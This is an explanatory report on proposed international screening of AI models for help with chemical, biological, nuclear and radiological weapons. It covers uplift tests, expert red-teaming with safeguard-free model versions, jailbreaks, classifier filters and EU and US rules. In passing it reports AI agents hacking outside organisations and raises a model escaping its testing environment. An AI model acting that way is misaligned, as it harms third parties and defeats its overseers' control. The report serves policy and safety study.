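# International screening of AI systems for help with weapons of mass destruction, and its enforcement across borders

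## What would an international screening arrangement do?

International screening of AI systems for weapons help is a proposal partway between arms control and product regulation. Several states would agree to require developers to have advanced AI systems tested for whether they could help someone make or use a nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical or explosive weapon. These states would act against developers who fail or avoid the tests. As of October 2026, no binding international agreement of this kind is known to be in force. So far there are only national and European Union laws that address part of the problem, tests that some governments run with the companies' consent, and a number of proposals.

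### The concern

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can answer questions about chemistry or biology. Its developer may sell access to it worldwide or publish it for anyone to copy. The worry is that a person or small group without the right training could use such a model to overcome the obstacles that have so far kept weapons of mass destruction mostly in the hands of states. The model, its user and the user's target may be in three different countries, so no single government's law covers the whole case.

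Three treaties already restrict weapons of mass destruction. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) bars all its members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, though unlike the chemical treaty it has no organisation to implement it. All three treaties bind states and long predate today's general-purpose AI.

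Existing weapons bans still apply when AI helps to design the weapon. Marc-Michael Blum makes this point about chemical weapons in his part of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention's "general-purpose criterion" ties the ban to a chemical's purpose rather than to a fixed list, so the ban also covers chemicals nobody has made yet. Every EU member state also has laws against developing chemical and biological weapons, so a person in the EU who built one with a chatbot's help would already be committing a crime. However, the treaties do not address the company that supplied the chatbot. None of them obliges a developer to find out what its model can do, and screening would fill this gap.

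The nearest existing instrument is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which places legal and operational requirements on all UN members to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Blum cites Thomas Wuchte, a former US coordinator for the resolution, who wanted its supporting committee to consider extending trade controls to new technologies, including AI. Wuchte found the committee reluctant even to discuss the idea.

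Vijay Pande, who runs a life-sciences fund at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2023 that restricting what AI can learn about biology and chemistry would be far more dangerous than the risk of bioterrorism. He also dismissed one demonstration that AI could propose toxic molecules, because toxic molecules are easy to come by. Blum thinks this second argument is misleading. States that once had chemical weapons stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the cold war, which suggests to him that an effective chemical weapon may be about as hard to design as an effective drug. That is a fair answer to Pande's point about toxicity, but it does not show how much a chatbot helps. Blum wrote in January 2025 that knowledge of AI's use in chemical weapons still came largely from thought experiments and small studies.

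Blum concluded from this that waiting could be the better course for the EU, provided it prepared a framework in advance and decided what would trigger it. He reasoned that rules on a fast-moving technology are hard to change once in place, that the risks were still unclear, and that some companies might welcome early regulation because they expected it to be weak. His argument counts against heavy restrictions more than against testing, since a government would learn from tests that a trigger point had come. He also asked for public money to develop reproducible standards for rating the risks.

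### Uplift, safeguards and frontier models

The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with other sources such as the internet. To use invented numbers, if 1 in 100 determined groups would succeed using libraries and search engines, and 3 in 100 would succeed if they also had the model, the uplift is 2 in 100. A model that recites a passage from a standard textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the passage looks alarming.

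Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and limit who can use the system. A model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge may be fairly safe to offer behind strong safeguards, while a less capable model with none may not be. This report therefore uses "screening" to mean testing both for uplift and for the strength of the safeguards, with a decision on release or use that depends on the result, and it treats tests that cannot affect what happens to the model as research.

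Most proposals would concentrate screening on frontier models. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes these as the most advanced general-purpose systems, able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Laws often identify them by the computing power used to train them, because a regulator can know that figure before anyone tests the model. But that figure is only a proxy for danger, and it goes out of date. The frontier advances every few months while the knowledge needed for a given weapon stays much the same, so a model that is no longer among the most advanced can be as useful to an attacker as before. A capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government must act, avoids this problem because it applies whatever the model's size or age. However, someone has to test a model to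 know whether it has reached that level.

Open-weight models make all of this harder. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to these copies, and the developer cannot recall them.

### From a duty to test to a sanction abroad

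Any screening arrangement needs five things: a duty to test, a test, a decision, a sanction, and a way to apply all four across borders. The easiest way to see why is to follow an imaginary company that has just trained a new frontier model.

The company needs a reason to submit its model. If testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline, and those that take part are likely to be the ones with least to hide. A law that requires testing has to specify which models it covers and when they must be tested. By the time a model is released to the public, the company's staff may have been using it for months, and a later update may change what it can do. An open-weight model has to be tested before its weights are published, because the developer can't recall them afterwards.

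Someone then has to measure uplift and test the safeguards. This could be the company, an outside firm or an AI institute (a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute). The methods are difficult and still developing. A serious test also needs sensitive knowledge about weapons, which governments are unwilling to share widely, and access to the model, which the company is unwilling to share.

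The company or a regulator must compare the test result with a capability threshold and decide whether to release the model, release it with stronger safeguards or to fewer people, or hold it back. The threshold has to be defined in terms of what the test measures. If the law forbids "serious" uplift and the test produces a score on a set of questions, someone must decide beforehand which score counts as serious. Otherwise, every bad result will lead to an argument about what it means.

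A company that ignores the screening decision must face a sanction, perhaps a fine, exclusion from the market or the loss of supplies it depends on. The sanction must also apply to companies that never took the test, because otherwise a developer with a dangerous model would do better to skip the test than to take it and fail.

The steps described so far could all happen inside one country. An international arrangement has to carry them out among several. An allied regime is limited to chosen states, which set common rules and may deny benefits to outsiders. A multilateral regime is open in principle to every state, usually under a treaty or the United Nations. Either kind may use mutual recognition, where one state accepts another's test or certificate as its own, so that our company need not repeat the process in each market. Recognition requires trust, and members will want verification,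 which is a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement and not simply passing their own national champions.

If the company is based in a country that has not joined, members can act against it only through extraterritorial reach, which means applying a state's law to people or conduct outside its territory. States do this routinely in criminal law. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a federal crime for an American to use a weapon of mass destruction abroad, or to threaten to. But that rule applies to the attacker, and to a citizen already under U.S. authority. A foreign firm whose product an attacker consulted has a much weaker connection to the member states, especially if it has no staff or property in any of them.

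The five parts depend on one another, and a strong part does not make up for a missing one. Excellent tests do not help if a developer has no duty to take them, and a strict domestic duty does little about a model that users can download from abroad.

### Which weapons count

"Weapon of mass destruction" has no single legal meaning, so an arrangement would have to choose one. The UN definition dates from 1948, when the Commission for Conventional Armaments needed to distinguish these weapons from conventional ones. As quoted in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990), it excludes ordinary explosives and covers atomic explosive weapons, weapons using radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other listed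 weapons.

American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction differently. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code includes "any destructive device", a category that covers bombs and grenades. It also includes weapons that kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. Congress has rewritten parts of the list since it passed the section in 1994. The chemical entry originally read "poison gas", and the biological entry referred to a disease organism until 2002.

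The two definitions also differ on scale. The 1948 wording covers new weapons only if their effects are comparable to those of the weapons already listed. The American wording is based on weapon type, so a home-made bomb that could kill one person meets it. That makes sense in a statute for prosecuting attackers, where the number of potential victims should not decide whether a bomber goes free. Screening, however, has to identify the few kinds of help dangerous enough to justify holding back a product with millions of legitimate users.

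Policy documents use two abbreviations, CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CBRNE when high-yield explosives are included. Explosives fit poorly with the other four categories. They are common, and information about them was widely available long before chatbots, so what a model adds is likely to be small and hard to measure. They also have lawful uses in mining, quarrying and demolition, and an engineer's question may look much like a bomber's. No treaty bans explosives as a class, so states have no agreed prohibition to build on.

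Most AI rules leave them out as well. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act, directs developers of the riskiest models to assess four dangers by default. Bruun and colleagues list these as CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's explanation of the act gives lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of large-scale harm.

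Models should still refuse to help people build bombs. Developers can train them to refuse, and a state can require that training, without making the release of a frontier model depend on whether the training works. An arrangement that did include explosives would at least have to specify a minimum yield, because the American definition, adopted unchanged, would cover hand grenades. The case for including radiological weapons is stronger, since they have been on the UN's list since 1948, although none of the three treaties deals with them specifically.

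### Rules for military AI

Screening concerns what users might do with a civilian AI product, whereas diplomatic talks on military AI concern what states' own armed forces do with it, including whether a machine may select a target and who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between the two subjects within the United Nations, where the new scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance both have mandates limited to non-military uses.

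The best-known recent text on military AI came out of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. REAIM (2026) opens by listing the possible benefits of military AI if armed forces use it well, including less danger to personnel, better protection of civilians and better-informed decisions. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. They endorsed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight where national security allows. A later list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 endorsing states, still without the United States or China.

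The principles include risk assessment and "robust testing", but under them armed forces test military capabilities that they intend to use themselves. This differs from screening because testing a targeting system, for example, would not show whether a commercial chatbot can help an amateur make a nerve agent.

The motives differ too. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments at the summit faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits, but not limits that bind them and leave their adversaries free. Screening civilian models would restrict a state's armed forces less, and rival governments can both want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The absence of Washington and Beijing from the REAIM list is therefore weak evidence of how either would respond to a screening proposal. Screening would still have a downside for both governments, because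 it would test companies they rely on in their economic and technological competition.

Civilian and military AI are harder to separate in practice than in diplomacy. The EU's AI Act exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes. Yet Blum, in the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, expects that any state wanting new chemical weapons would find it easiest to exploit civilian advances, by compelling its own companies to hand over technology or by stealing it from another country's. He sees no other way for non-state actors. Controls on civilian models would therefore also slow some military misuse. They would be much weaker against a government that can order a developer on its own soil to switch off the safeguards, and the weapons treaties are still the main legal barrier to that danger.

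## How is an AI system tested for weapons help?

To measure uplift directly, a tester has to recruit people, give the model to only some of them and compare how well the two groups do, which takes months. In most tests, the tester instead measures something easier, such as the model's score on an exam, and infers the uplift from that. Much of the uncertainty about screening comes from this inference.

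### Question sets

The cheapest test is a set of exam questions. Experts have to write them, but after that a developer can run them on every new model at little cost. For example, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam that includes images.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, treats a score on this exam as notable once it reaches the average for human experts, 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the model, gives it a score of 0.58. Two slightly older Claude models scored about the same. When every new model scores around two and a half times the expert average, the exam no longer gives much warning.

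Small differences in such scores are also a poor basis for a legal threshold. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the exam. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, and they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic doesn't think these differences are meaningful, and it is probably right. But a rule with a threshold of 0.57 would have applied only to Opus 5 under the old software and only to Mythos 5 under the new.

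A bigger problem is that an exam tests the model without a person using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. An exam also doesn't cover the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

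### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They generally used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They then rated how much the model helped, from 0 if it added nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches to 4 if it provided rare insights that few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields, and nobody gave it a 4.

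Red-teamers notice faults that an exam would miss. They found that the model produced optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to question the model tended to catch these errors, while others kept working from them. The help a person gets therefore depends partly on what they already know, which makes it hard for an expert to judge what a novice would gain.

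The panels are also small. Anthropic describes ratings from three chemists. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0, so an average would not reflect any of their opinions.

Anthropic and Frontier Design Group also ran an exercise with a harmless goal. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

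That may be right, but there were only five teams, and all of them had the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it. A comparison team without the model would have tested that claim.

### Multi-step tasks

Making a weapon takes many steps, any of which can fail, so testers also give models long assignments to see whether they can keep a complicated plan coherent from beginning to end. Anthropic uses two in virology, which it developed with SecureBio and two other firms, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. But the model produces only a plan on a computer, and a grader has to decide whether it would work.

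That decision can go badly wrong. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and another SecureBio test measures whether a model can design an order that would pass the screening and still be useful to an attacker. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, whereas even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten. However, Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work biologically, and it plans to stop using the test. A government that had written this test into a regulation would soon be requiring a test that a leading developer no longer trusts.

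To test for help with novel weapons, Anthropic uses a task in designing genetic sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has also given the task to 57 people working in machine learning and biology, and their results make a model's score much easier to interpret. However, designing a sequence is only one part of making a weapon.

Refusals can distort any of these tests. A model that declines to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly, so Anthropic took several of its results from the helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally. An outside tester cannot easily produce such a version of a model whose weights are secret, so a screening law would have to require the developer to supply it.

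### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, the most direct kind of test. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the same access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content.

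For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. Participants had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

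The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the four main laboratory tasks, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them.

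Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a more than doubled chance of success.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives some evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

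The transcripts suggest why AI did not help more. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

The trial used models from mid-2025. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available partway through. Later models are more capable, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. One of the two funders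 was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

Repeating such a trial before every release would be impractical. The laboratory work took eight weeks and the results came out six months later, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks apart in September 2026. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods but says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. A government could instead pay for a large trial every year or so and use it to interpret scores on the cheaper tests. Without such trials, a regulator has little basis for saying which exam score corresponds to a dangerous amount of help.

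### What developers concluded about their 2026 models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons.

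Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reports only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Those weaknesses included few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models for biological and chemical danger as a separate category. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT‑5.5 Instant is the first Instant model that the company treats as "High" in this category, and the company has added safeguards as a result.

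Both companies speak of "treating" a model as dangerous, which is weaker than finding that it is. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, so it makes the conservative assumption that the model does. The document's opening summary is firmer, stating as a judgement that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The difference matters little while the company's response is to add safeguards. If a law attached penalties or delays to passing a threshold, a developer would have much less reason to make the conservative assumption.

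These conclusions sound more alarming than the results of the laboratory trial. The models are a year newer, and the companies are allowing for error. The companies also rely heavily on exams, written plans and expert ratings, while the trial tested how well novices could do practical laboratory work. The published results do not show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from the choice of test.

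Outsiders supplied some of the evidence behind Anthropic's judgements. SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics helped create tests, outside experts took part in the red-teaming, and independent specialists graded the crop disease exercise. But Anthropic itself decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and it published no independent verdict on that decision.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, as external evaluators. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and examined whether the model would speed up AI research, so its work was not an outside check on the weapons judgement. METR also states that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

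A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revision is reasonable while the science is still developing, but "below CB-2" may therefore refer to different standards in different years. Government institutes also provide outside evidence, mostly through the voluntary joint tests described in a later section.

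### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

Most of the published evidence concerns biology. All of Anthropic's automated weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 are about biology, so its judgement about chemical weapons depends mainly on a few experts, including the three who disagreed widely. This is only a small advance on the thought experiments and small studies that Blum described in the January 2025 compendium by Reinhold and colleagues.

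The two companies' thresholds do not cover radiological weapons or high-yield explosives. An arrangement that covered these weapons and explosives would need its own definition of dangerous help and a baseline for what people can already find without AI.

Testing for help with nuclear weapons is difficult for a different reason: governments classify much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. Without that knowledge, a private company cannot write a reliable answer key and may not know which innocent-looking detail matters. In a press release quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic called information about nuclear weapons "particularly sensitive" and said the risks are hard for a company to evaluate alone.

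An international arrangement would have the same problem. The states with nuclear weapons would know which answers were correct, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire such weapons. They could tell other members that a model had passed or failed, but often could not show them why.

### Testing the safeguards

The tests described so far measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Safeguards need their own tests because a developer can offer the same model with different protections. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted users with looser filters. One uplift test covers both, but the safeguards on each have to be tested separately.

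Testers send the model harmful requests and count the unsafe answers, then send harmless requests and count the refusals. Some harmful requests are single questions, and others are long conversations in which a user may approach the subject gradually. A new model can do better than its predecessor on one kind and worse on the other. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but gave safe answers to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal substances.

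These tests cover only the attacks that testers thought to try. A user may find a new way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, a week after the system passes. Anthropic therefore also pays outsiders to report weaknesses and keeps measures ready to respond to new jailbreaks.

Safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A certificate issued at launch would no longer have described the filters in use, so a screening law would have to specify which later changes require a new test.

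Anthropic developed one of its filters with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's nuclear stockpile. The filter, a type of program called a classifier, sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, after partnering with the agency for more than a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

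The agency compiled a list of signs of nuclear risk, which became the basis for the classifier, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and the agency checked whether it had sorted them correctly. This division of labour suits a subject with many secrets, because officials can mark an answer right or wrong without explaining the physics behind it.

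The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. Anthropic runs it on Claude's traffic and says early data suggests it works well there. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

The 96% figure measures the filter's accuracy, not how much nuclear help Claude could give to someone who got past it. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, missing a dangerous conversation and flagging a harmless one, which have very different consequences. A few hundred prompts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 300 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. A popular service may receive many millions of harmless queries a day, so a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms or more.

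### False alarms and a duty to report users

Suppose a service receives 100 million queries a day, 10 of them malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. All these numbers are invented, and the error rates are far lower than a test with 300 prompts could establish.

On an average day, the filter catches 9.9 of the 10 malicious queries. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,990 harmless queries, or about 100,000, so about one flagged query in 10,000 is malicious.

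Catching more malicious queries would hardly change this, because the filter already catches nearly all of them. The false alarms come from the enormous number of harmless queries. For half the flagged queries to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million, 10,000 times lower than in the example.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the service just declines to answer, one harmless query in a thousand goes unanswered. Most users would never notice, but the refusals would fall heavily on chemists, virologists and nuclear engineers, whose ordinary questions look most like an attacker's. That is a reason to give vetted researchers looser filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

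A duty to report every flagged user to the police would be much harder to justify. The service in the example would send more than 36 million reports a year, and only about one in 10,000 would be a real case. Spending five minutes on each report would occupy over 1,000 officials full time, and they would probably stop reading carefully because real cases would be so rare. The state would also collect millions of private conversations, nearly all from innocent people.

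Running the flagged queries through a second filter would reduce false alarms. If the second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 100 false alarms and 9.8 real cases would remain, so roughly one flag in 11 would be real. In practice, both filters will often flag the same harmless questions because those questions resemble weapons questions, so more false alarms would remain.

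Looking at a user's behaviour over time is more promising, because someone trying to make a weapon would probably ask many related questions, while a curious student might ask one. A reasonable duty to report users to the police would therefore apply only after a trained person had reviewed the pattern and found specific grounds for concern. Before imposing that duty, a government should ask how often the filter wrongly flags ordinary traffic. Members of an international arrangement would also have to agree whether reports go to the police where the developer is based or where the user lives, and some users live under governments that would misuse the reports.

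## What do national and EU rules require?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a company to get government permission before releasing an AI model, even if the company's own tests show that the model could help a biology undergraduate make a dangerous pathogen. China requires companies to register many chatbots before offering them to the public, but nobody outside its government knows whether regulators check for weapons help when they decide. A company that releases such a model could still face penalties, depending on where it does business. The EU could investigate and impose a heavy fine. California could impose a much smaller fine if the company broke its own published rules. The US federal government and the UK government rely on developers' promises.

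### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to a screening law. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Article 55 requires providers to red-team and otherwise test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

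The act mentions CBRN dangers in its preamble but not in Article 55. The Commission has removed most of the doubt about whether the article covers them. It told providers of the most advanced models that they must address CBRN incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

A company that signs the voluntary Code of Practice must decide in advance how much CBRN risk it would accept, define levels of risk by what a model can do, and test each model against them. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. It then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company also promises not to release a model whose risk is above the acceptable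 level until it has reduced that risk.

This is nearly the whole sequence of test, threshold and decision, but each company sets its own threshold. Two signatories could therefore get the same result from the same test and make opposite decisions while both comply with the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, that X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta has not signed. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

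Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

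A bad result can keep a model off the EU market, but only if the Commission intervenes. The act imposes no waiting period before release, so customers may already be using a model while officials investigate it. That is tolerable for many products, but an order to withdraw a model would come too late if the developer had already published its weights.

### What followed the first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which matter for weapons screening. The other set went to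 more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

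Information requests come before formal proceedings. As of early December, the Commission is not known to have opened any proceedings against a provider of a general-purpose model, evaluated a model under its new powers, restricted one or fined anyone. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic also concern hacking, so they are little evidence of how strictly the Commission would enforce the act in cases involving weapons.

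They have exposed a possible gap in the act, though. Euronews asked whether it covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. If the act has few rules for what happens before release, it may also have few for a company whose staff alone have access to a dangerous model for months.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained of another weakness, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. They are right that this matters more than the size of the fine, because even a €600 million penalty will not deter providers if the regulator cannot tell a careful CBRN test from a careless one.

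### Federal policy in the United States

The American government tests models only when their developers agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CAISI cannot stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), a repost of a press report.

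President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Officials had become alarmed in April, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins. Developers would give the government access to certain models under the framework for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

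The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Taft says the tests measure advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify, so the order adds little to CAISI's existing work on weapons. Under its terms, the order also cannot be used to create mandatory licensing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory tests that cover biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

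In practice, the government may have more influence than the order suggests. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticising the strategy as "ad-hoc". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in a newsletter, *The strongest AI bills yet*, that one proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If this is accurate, American developers already accept something like an unofficial veto, but an ally would find it hard to rely on because it has no public criteria.

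### The White House Accord and the new task force

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for advanced AI. Its four points focus on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) confirms, and it carries no penalty.

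*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that the companies' monitoring should prevent. The "weapons" in the title are autonomous weapons such as drones, which the Accord does not regulate.

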